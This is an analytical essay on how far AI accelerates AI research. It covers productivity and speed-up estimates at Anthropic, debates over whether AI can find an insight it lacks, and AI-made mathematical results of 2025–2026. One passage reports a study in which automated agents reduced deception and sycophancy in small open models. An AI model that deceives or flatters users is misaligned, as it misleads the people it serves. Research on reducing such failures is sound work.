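Labs can count code much more easily than they can run trials. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

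Kwa (2026) calculated what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else got faster, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives an output multiplier of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The uplift barely changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than Cobb–Douglas assumes. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code. That would free a lot of time for thinking, and the uplift would be 2.75. If extra code can largely replace thinking, researchers would spend more time coding, so AI would have to make each hour only about five times as productive for the same increase in code, and the uplift would be 2.91.

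This agreement is a coincidence, because it holds only when the rise in code is close to 7.4-fold. For a 45-fold rise, the same equations give an uplift anywhere from 3.7 to 12. The October figure is more impressive than the earlier one but a much worse guide to how productive researchers have become.

Kwa also discusses several reasons why eight times the code may be worth less than eight times as much:

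- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as it was, the uplift falls to about 2.
- People now write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics as a single check.
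- AI probably helps most with low-stakes code. Allowing for that gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66.
- Writing code with AI is fun, so people may do more of it than the research needs.

His central guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If AI also made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times faster, his first figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

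Research also depends on compute, so it speeds up by less than the uplift. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. If the exponent, α, is 0.25, doubling takes an uplift of 16. This explains how Anthropic's staff could report a fourfold uplift in March 2026 while the company wrote in April that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its overall pace.

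### Measuring the pace of a whole lab

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August. This measures Claude's share of the work, and only indirectly how fast the work went. If the work Claude led had taken no human time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35 times. People still supervised that work, which lowers the figure, but Claude also helped with most of the remaining 74%, which raises it.

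The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR staff who read the private version calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

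METR then made its own estimate, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They tracked an index that combines the company's scores on many benchmarks, and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025.

The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The 1.4 is the nearest thing here to a figure for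 other labs, since most of the detailed measurements come from Anthropic.

The evidence has two large gaps. Anthropic blacked out more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that most of the tasks behind the index have clear right answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

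METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the doubling, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR should also have allowed for the computing power used in experiments, since a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips. When Tadepalli accounts for the computing power used in experiments, using Greenblatt's exponents, AI's share of the doubling falls below half.

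If labour and experiment compute both double, research goes twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, so AI's labour explains less than half of the increase in speed even if AI supplied all the extra labour.

Together, METR and Tadepalli estimate that AI itself sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 at most. That is consistent with a labour uplift of 2.5, which gives a speed-up of 1.66 when raised to Greenblatt's exponent. Kwa's February range for α fits less well, because with α at 0.25, a speed-up of 1.66 would take more than seven times as much labour. Either labour matters more than he assumed, or AI was contributing much more labour by autumn than he estimated in July.

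### How much of the speed-up reaches the search for a new idea

Everything so far concerns improving current methods. Someone looking for a missing insight also writes code, runs experiments and reads results. AI should speed up that work in much the same way, but its effect on choosing what to look for may be different.

The gains in Anthropic's own tests are uneven. Anthropic regularly gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In this test, the goal is fixed and Claude can check every attempt with a timer.

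In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

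Claude picked a better next step than a human researcher at 64% of the 129 moments tested. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it first looks, because Anthropic chose those moments for the researcher's wrong turns. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore useful for catching mistakes, but it usually doesn't improve on researchers' best choices.

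AI probably speeds up the search for a new idea less than it speeds up improving an old one, because more of the searchers' work consists of choices. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, describes a slow scenario in which AI only doubles the speed of people looking for breakthroughs. In his fast scenario, human creativity is still the bottleneck, but AI lets people run so many more experiments that they make discoveries by chance. He wrote both scenarios to clarify the question and offers no data for either. They imply that the speedup depends on whether new ideas come mainly from careful thought or from trying a lot of things.

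Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. For ordinary ideas like these, the bottleneck is testing and judging them. Ideas as big as the transformer could still be scarce.

The exponents may favour the search, though, because a new learning algorithm can often be shown to work on a small model. If experiments need little compute, a shortage of chips slows researchers less and α is higher. The next table combines the two effects. The first row uses the low end of Kwa's February estimates, the second uses his July estimate, and the third assumes that AI has improved a good deal since then. The last column uses an invented value for a search that needs few chips.

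| Uplift for the people searching | α = 0.25 | α = 0.55 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| 2.5 | 1.26 | 1.66 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2.42 | 3.62 |

A search with a low uplift and cheap experiments speeds up by the same factor (1.26) as one with a high uplift and expensive experiments. AI speeds up the search a lot only if both the uplift and α are high.

Experiments on new ideas may be expensive. OpenAI researchers who worked outside LLMs reportedly complained that they got too little computing power to test their ideas properly. Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models on less data, has raised far more money than it needs to pay its couple of dozen staff. Some ideas look poor until someone tries them at scale, as neural networks did for decades. If the missing insight is one of those, small tests won't show that it works, however fast AI can run them.

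The searchers may also have worse tools, since Anthropic's staff can use its best models before they are released to people at universities and neolabs. AI may also help less with unusual methods, because it has had less existing code to learn from.

We can count these speed-ups as extra effort in the effort model. For the illustrative insight, with N = 20, a start in 2017 and 11% annual growth in the field, the chance of finding it by the end of 2036 is 37% without a speed-up. A constant speed-up from the start of 2027 raises the chance to 41% if AI makes the search 1.3 times as fast, and to 47% if it makes the search twice as fast. But AI is unlikely to stay at its 2026 level for ten years. If the speed-up starts at 1.3 and doubles every two years, the chance is 64%, so how fast the speed-up grows matters more than whether it is 1.3 or 2 today.

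## Whether AI can help find a capability it lacks: the arguments

Counting AI's help as extra research effort assumes that AI can contribute to this particular search. Many people doubt it, because the search is for an ability that AI doesn't have. Their circularity objection goes like this:

1. Finding the missing insight takes some ability, X.
2. Current AI lacks X.
3. Therefore current AI can't find the insight.

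People who accept this often conclude that AI won't shorten the wait. But "can't find the insight" could mean that AI can't find it alone, that it can't speed up the people who are looking, or that it can't even widen the search by trying things nobody has time to try.

The argument supports only the claim that AI can't find the insight alone. Presumably some people have X, so a team of people and AI has it too, and AI can do the parts of the work that don't require X. By Amdahl's law, the size of those parts limits the speed-up. If AI does its parts instantly, the search goes five times as fast when people have to do a fifth of the work, but only 1.1 times as fast when they have to do nine tenths. So the argument implies a long wait only if most of the searchers' time goes on work that requires X.

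### Whether a searcher needs the ability it is looking for

Evolution is a counterexample to the first premise, since it produced general intelligence without having any. Programmers also write chess programs that easily beat them. A process can find an ability it lacks if it gets enough attempts and can reliably distinguish better results from worse ones.

It may need an enormous number of attempts, though. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen agrees that a big enough artificial evolution would eventually produce AGI, but he expects early tries to produce almost nothing. Shortcuts that save computing power would probably also cut off directions the search needs. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a similar point about automated searches for learning algorithms in *You can't imitation learn how to continual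 learn* (2026). He writes that even ambitious searches choose among options that take only about 100 bits to specify, whereas a single page of code takes thousands of bits even after compression.

Evolution also had better feedback in one respect. As Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pointed out to Abram Demski in their 2025 debate, a genetic change succeeds or fails over an organism's whole life, whether it affects thoughts that take half a second or projects that take five years. AI researchers learn mostly from short tasks and small training runs, so an automated search would tend to find improvements that show up quickly. (He also sees this as a big advantage in speed, and expects people to make AGI about a million times faster than evolution did.)

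The first premise is therefore false as a general rule, but lacking X may make the search for it much harder. How much harder depends on what is missing. An AI that needs a lot of data to learn can still design a data-efficient algorithm, because it has already been trained on the machine-learning literature. A lack of continual learning is a bigger obstacle, since a researcher on a long project has to build on what they learned in the first months. The objection is strongest if AI lacks originality, because the search for a new idea depends on it.

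### How much of the ability AI already has

The second premise treats X as something AI either has or doesn't. Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if it starts in the person who has it, even if somebody else had it earlier. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word. He thinks LLMs instead get their concepts from what people have written.

Demski replied that LLMs are a little bit creative. He cited an experiment in which an LLM trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this only showed a model attaching a name to concepts it already had. But he said that a trained LLM has a "tiny but nonzero" amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, so even he doesn't hold the second premise in its strict form.

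A tiny amount of the missing capability could be enough if each attempt takes few resources. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas is worth pursuing, but only one in a thousand of an AI's. An AI that produces a hundred times as many ideas then has as many worth pursuing, provided someone can test them all. Mathematicians have begun to credit AI with ideas. In August 2026 James Maynard of Oxford said that a result from an unreleased Claude model seemed to supply a "new real idea", according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*.

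### Reasons to expect a small speed-up

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that AGI will come from a different kind of learning algorithm than LLMs use, one more like the human brain's. Byrnes expects LLMs to help people find it the way PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), arXiv (a website where researchers post papers) and Google already help them.

This view still allows for some help, since those tools did speed up research. But researchers have had steadily better tools throughout the history of AI, so the intervals between past advances already include their effect. If LLMs are just the next tool, they give forecasters no reason to expect shorter intervals. Byrnes's own guess for AGI is "probably 5–25 years".

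He thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. Their experiments need little computing power or code, so they gain little from AI that saves chips and programming time.

Byrnes also argues that a simple idea can take a very long time to find. One of his examples is the study of cause and effect, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework for it.

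Benson-Tilsen thinks AI can speed up the search, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. He argues that people who get ten times as much spare time don't have ten times as many deep ideas. He also doesn't expect AI to learn to have such ideas from human writing. Mathematicians rarely publish their discarded attempts, so their papers contain the results but little of the thinking that led to them.

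Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay is also an objection to the effort model. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because the field is increasing its inputs so fast. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument holds only if the field is increasing all the inputs it needs. He thinks great thinkers working on the nature of intelligence are one such input, and that their number has grown only somewhat. Many of the field's newcomers scale up or vary existing ideas, and extra people hardly speed up insights that have to come one after another.

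A third sceptical argument came up in an online debate about very short timelines that began in December 2024. One forecasting method discussed there started from the date when AI would master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and full automation of AI research. A sceptic suggested that the method neglected the invention of new concepts. AI might become less useful as the work requires more ingenuity, and automating ingenuity might itself take a lot of ingenuity. Making the engineering five times as fast doesn't solve this chicken-and-egg problem.

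The sceptic's example was belief propagation, a method for calculating with probabilities that Pearl published in 1982. It would have run on a 1960s computer, so a lack of faster machines or more programmers hadn't delayed it. But the statistician Radford Neal pointed out that Robert Gallager had already invented it around 1960, for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Neal had helped show in 1996 that the two methods were the same.

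A tool that could read every paper and notice the connection between Gallager's work and Pearl's might have saved Pearl's field about twenty years. But reading widely may not have been enough, because Gallager's version was an approximation for one kind of problem, and Pearl at first wanted exact answers, which restricted the problems he could solve. Another participant thought the real breakthrough was combining the two by using the approximation on all sorts of problems.

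### Reasons to expect a large speed-up

Kokotajlo disagreed. He denied that AI needs a new paradigm before it can produce new paradigms, and that very fast, very good coding would do little to help people think of them. He also asked why closing the gap would take years even if research went five times as fast.

The time needed depends on how much of the research AI speeds up. If AI makes only half of the work five times as fast, a gap that would normally take ten years to close still takes six.

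Kokotajlo also thought the burden of proof lay with the sceptics, because experts had repeatedly named something LLMs could never do and then watched them do it a year or two later. Others replied that these past surprises don't show that current methods will reach AGI within two or three years. That's a fair reply about dates, but Kokotajlo's point still counts against anyone who says LLMs completely lack some ability but can't say how to measure it.

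Another participant doubted that inventing a paradigm is very different from good engineering. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined self-play, tree search and a type of neural network that earlier game-playing programs had used. On this view, its design was clever engineering that only looked like a breakthrough afterwards. If the missing insight is a similar combination, AI that can build and test combinations quickly would help greatly.

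Demski argued that AI can speed up the search without matching people at everything. It only needs to keep improving at the abilities that AI research requires, and the abilities that lag can catch up later. As AI takes over the laborious parts, researchers get more time to think, and he expects shifts as big as chat training and reasoning training to come faster and faster. A failed idea is also only a small setback for an AI company, which usually finds out quickly and can try another one.

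One objection is that labs have plenty of money, so they would already have hired many more engineers if engineering were holding them back. But AI engineers could be nearly free and work ten times as fast as people, day and night. Ten ordinary engineers can't replace one who is ten times as fast when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

### Ideas and tests as substitutes or complements

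Much of this disagreement is about whether extra tests can make up for a shortage of ideas. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if they only work together. The AI Futures Project's formula for labour and computing power also works for ideas and tests, with ρ again setting how easily one input replaces the other. The table assumes that ideas and tests have equal weight, and that AI multiplies the number of tests without adding any ideas. The last column uses the same illustrative insight as before, with the field growing by 11% a year and the speed-up starting in 2027.

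| How well tests replace ideas | Search speed with 10 times the tests | Search speed with 100 times the tests | Chance of finding the insight by the end of 2036, with 10 times the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 58% |
| Fairly well (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 10 | 52% |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 37% |

Benson-Tilsen's limit of about a twofold speedup fits the third row, where the search can never go more than twice as fast, however many tests AI runs. Demski's description of companies trying things until something works fits the first or second row.

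The chance of finding the insight varies less than the speed-ups do, because in the effort model each further advance needs more effort. If every researcher-year counts equally, and the yearly chance without AI starts at 5%, the ten-year chance is 58% with no speed-up, 79% with the speed-up in the third row and 99% with the one in the first row. So a forecaster who thinks this particular idea isn't getting harder to find should care much more about who is right about the speed-up.

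Neither side has good data on ρ. Anthropic's staff have more ideas than they can pursue, which suggests tests are scarce, but most of those ideas are for improving Claude. The toy-model researchers in Byrnes's argument can already test their ideas with little compute, and they still haven't found the algorithm he expects. That suggests ideas are scarce, unless the right idea only works at a larger scale than they can test.

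### Ways around weak continual learning

If continual learning is the missing ability, an adequate but cruder substitute would weaken the circularity objection. Some people at Anthropic expect continual learning itself to be easier to achieve than it looks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence of this, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the missing abilities in 2026.

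The simplest workaround is for AI to write notes and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this will be quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using notes and finding information in long texts. It isn't fully reliable yet. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tends to bring up irrelevant notes, while Claude ignores them.

A model could also keep everything in its context, the text it can see while it works. One commentator estimated that a person reads or thinks perhaps 40,000 tokens (word fragments) a day, or about 44 million in three years. That was about 44 times the context AI companies offered at the time, a large gap but not an absurd one.

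Byrnes thinks notes and long contexts can't replace changes to the model itself. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines an LLM that was trained on data without any linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and is then given several textbooks on it in its context. Each chapter depends on the earlier ones. A person who studies for weeks changes their brain, so the next page makes more sense. The LLM's network stays fixed, and for every new token it has to make sense of the textbooks from scratch, in as many steps as it has layers. Its own notes don't help, because they are more text that it doesn't understand.

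One commenter replied that an LLM could learn to write explanations tailored to itself, which it could take in quickly. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought that AI research might not require learning of that depth, since the concepts of statistics and machine learning are already in the training data.

That reply works well for improving current methods, but for a missing insight only if existing concepts are enough to express it, as they were for AlphaGo.

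A third workaround is for many copies of a model to pass on what they learn. Humanity builds up knowledge over centuries, even though each person dies, because each generation teaches the next. According to a comment on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Claude could do the same if a million copies of one version each worked for a week and Anthropic trained the next version on what they learned. Byrnes replied that models would make mistakes, train on them, and become more confident in them, so they would get worse over time.

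Another commenter answered that this needn't happen if the copies run experiments and collect new data, and people check the results. That seems right for fields where experiments reveal mistakes quickly. This is partly true of research on learning algorithms, since a researcher can train a small model and see whether it learns. But that test works much less well for an idea that looks useless until someone tries it on a large model.

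### Views in 2026

Byrnes has kept his main view, though he said in the 2026 interview that LLMs can now do more than he would have guessed if forced to. He also stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau". He thinks they could keep improving while some gaps never close, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming good at anything else. In mid-2026 he still expected that LLMs would always be worse than people at the research that leads to a new AI paradigm.

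In *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), another sceptic still thinks that transformers won't become transformative AI, but now considers it more likely that they will speed up the search for a new architecture. The writer expects transformative AI in 2 to 10 years and, because of this possible speed-up, puts more of the probability on the earlier years. This forecast combines a missing insight with a large speed-up in finding it. The expected wait is much shorter than Byrnes's, although both think LLMs lack something essential.

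In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for the Automated Coder earlier, so he is if anything further from the sceptics than before. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects to a later step in the argument, claiming that even if AI did all of AI research, that wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every domain.

### Observations that would decide

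A lab could run Byrnes's linear algebra example as an experiment by training a large LLM on data with all linear algebra removed, giving it the textbooks, and asking it questions that the textbooks don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, and as of March 2026 nobody had tried. Success would undermine his case against notes and long contexts. If the model failed, that would mean LLMs can't learn a new field by reading about it, though they might still help find an insight that combines old ideas. The test would be expensive because it needs a large model, since a small model's failure would prove little.

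Demski's prediction that big shifts will come faster is easier to check. OpenAI introduced chat training in November 2022 and reasoning training 22 months later. As of December 2026, another 27 months have passed, and Alexander's list of landmark discoveries, published in May, includes nothing newer than reasoning training. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, because labs keep their methods secret and people often take years to recognise a big advance.

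Benson-Tilsen named three things that he thought LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts of their own that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the LLMs of the time after training on 300 times less data.

He later said that the last figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. The first two would be stronger evidence about the circularity objection, because they involve producing ideas. He doesn't think benchmark scores can settle the question, because benchmarks favour short tasks with clear right answers.

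Measuring how much AI speeds up research today has a similar weakness. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that experiments in the next year or two will probably use AI that can't do every research step. Adding more AI agents then helps less and less, because they run out of steps they can do. Such results would fit Benson-Tilsen's limit of two, but they would also fit a limit that disappears once AI learns to do the last few steps.

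## What AI-made discoveries of 2025 and 2026 show

Most arguments about whether AI can help find an idea it lacks were made before AI had discovered much. In September 2025 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought AI could get an expert unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison 2025). A year later OpenAI released several hundred AI-made mathematical results on a single day, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

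The best evidence on whether AI can have new ideas now comes from mathematics. How far that evidence applies to finding a missing AI insight depends on what people contributed to each result, whether the key idea was new, and how much searching for a proof resembles searching for a learning method.

### The unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangements do much better, meaning that none could keep reaching n^(1+ε) pairs as n grows, for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by finding arrangements that do. In a simplified version of the proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

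*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, reports that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt. People supplied the problem, checked the proof, and then simplified and generalized it.

The points in Erdős's grid can be treated as numbers in a particular number system. The model replaced that system with an endless sequence of larger and larger ones. This was new for the unit distance problem, but mathematicians had known for decades how to build such sequences, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

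According to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, people had missed the disproof because finding it required someone to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, see promise in generalising the grid, and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions, but the model did.

Timothy Gowers, one of the other mathematicians who examined the proof, suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, three hints would take him most of the way: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of growing size. He guessed that the 2010 proof of a closely related conjecture would have needed a much longer list. On this view, AI in May 2026 was good at problems that needed only a few hints, which nobody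 had been patient enough to follow. Gowers didn't expect AI to stay limited to such problems.

The result also helped human researchers. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some of them used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems. Bloom said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. A partial success by AI could speed up the search for a missing insight in the same way.

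A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if you can undo such a map near every point, you can undo the whole map. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three variables. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with the work that led to the map.

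Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes a short calculation, because three different inputs give the same output. Finding it was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients have to equal zero at once, so a brute-force search would almost certainly have failed.

People later explained that the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics can be factored this way in three ways, so three inputs share an output. The ingredients are old, but nobody had combined them like this before. When Tao wrote about the map, he had no fully satisfying geometric reason why one of the steps works, and the conjecture was still open in two variables.

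### The Unique Games Conjecture

Both results were counterexamples. Gowers had been relieved to hear that the first was, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof of Erdős's conjecture to need a major new idea.

That relief soon ended, in August, when an OpenAI model called Astra produced proofs as well as counterexamples. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists the results, which include new lower bounds on the resources that certain computations need. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a huge class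 of problems that researchers believe to be hard.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs of this kind rely on an error-correcting code, a way of writing down an answer so that a few random checks expose mistakes. Moshkovitz said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She would have expected one of two other codes, and she thought a more natural proof might still exist.

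Human mathematicians had already done much of the groundwork. Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on related questions, and he and two students had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, using a new code they had found. After hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof, they posted a 95-page paper within three days, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). So human experts were also finding new codes, though OpenAI's model got further.

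On the day after the release, hardly anyone understood the proof. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. But OpenAI had also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people could know the theorem was true before they understood the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Byrnes's comparison

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. AI had proved a weaker statement by mid-October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude. The work took about six weeks and started from a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*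 (2026).

The plan was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Besides posing the question, Alpöge steered Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used decades ago on an easier analogue of the hypothesis, but one part of Stepanov's argument is hard to reproduce for whole numbers. Claude suggested how long a chain of known operations would have to be to imitate that part. Alpöge said that many such moments followed, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Most of the ideas were known, but the way of combining them was new and far from obvious.

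This proof affects an argument that Steven Byrnes made in 2025. People had told him that if a much better AI method than LLMs existed, somebody would have found it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he replied that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that billions of dollars might not have produced one either.

His basic point, that a simple idea can take very long to find, still holds. Generations of very able and motivated people looked for a proof and missed it for 167 years. The proof may also be fairly compact. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, and within five days somebody posted a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

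The comparison no longer supports expecting a long wait, though, because companies spent billions on general-purpose AI, which then supplied much of the proof. Byrnes also expected LLMs to help find a new paradigm only in the way Google or a software library does. But AI outpaced a mathematician who was near the end of a proof, which no search engine has done.

The proof also shows that past waiting times are a poor guide to future ones once a much better searcher starts working on a problem. At the end of 2025 the hypothesis had been open for 166 years, so Lindy's law gave it a 0.6% chance of being settled in 2026. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected one around 2035.

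These discoveries may overstate AI's chance of finding a particular missing insight, because there are many famous open problems and we notice only the ones that get solved. Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, pointed out that the best autonomous results came from running AI through whole lists of problems and keeping whatever it solved. An AI that solves 5% of a long list looks astonishing, but a 5% chance of finding one missing insight is much less impressive. This concern is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis because, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, people had named it for decades as the result to watch.

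### Discoveries in AI research

AI has also found new methods for AI itself, though the public examples are much smaller. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM proposes changes to a program and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

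The closest thing to an AI-made learning algorithm appears in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a system changes based on the results of its actions, and researchers normally design the rule for those changes by hand. Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the rule, let many game-playing agents learn with it, and adjusted the network to make the agents score higher. The resulting rule beat every existing one on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also beat several leading rules on tests that were not used to develop it.

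The search produced a learning algorithm that no person wrote, but people decided what information the algorithm would receive, what it could change, and that game scores would measure success. The search used numerical optimisation, not ideas generated by an LLM. The result is good evidence that machines can find better algorithms within a framework that people designed, but weaker evidence that they can find the framework.

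No lab has publicly credited an AI with a change as big as the transformer or reasoning training. Labs keep their best methods secret, so the lack of such an announcement is weaker evidence than it would have been ten years ago.

Anthropic has tested LLM agents as researchers more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models that anyone can download. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

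The agents didn't necessarily have better ideas on average. If 28 researchers offer one idea each and agents try 280 ideas of the same average quality, the best idea will come from the agents 91% of the time. If a score reliably picks out the best idea, trying many ideas can largely substitute for insight. Abram Demski's optimism about AI's help rests on something like this situation, where tests make up for a shortage of ideas.

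Models did much worse when they had to choose without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

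With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best score in August is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the lower scores in November don't show that models got worse. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which proposals would work. Still, if today's models had anything close to a good researcher's judgement, three new ones should have scored well above 50%.

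### Searches with and without a reliable test

The models that prove theorems often come from the same companies, and sometimes the same product lines, as the models that fail to rank research proposals. Their results differ mostly because the tasks differ. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and a computer can check a proof of it. Little is lost when the proof checker Lean rejects an attempt, and nobody has to trust the author's judgement about a proof it accepts.

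Even in mathematics, results can contain errors when they haven't been completely checked. OpenAI released only some of its October results with Lean proofs. According to Huxiu, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of sign errors and patched another 14.

A new learning method has no such check. It can fail because the idea is wrong, because someone tuned it badly, or because it only works on a much larger model. It can also work on a small model but carry over badly to a large one, as the Claude agents' supervision method did.

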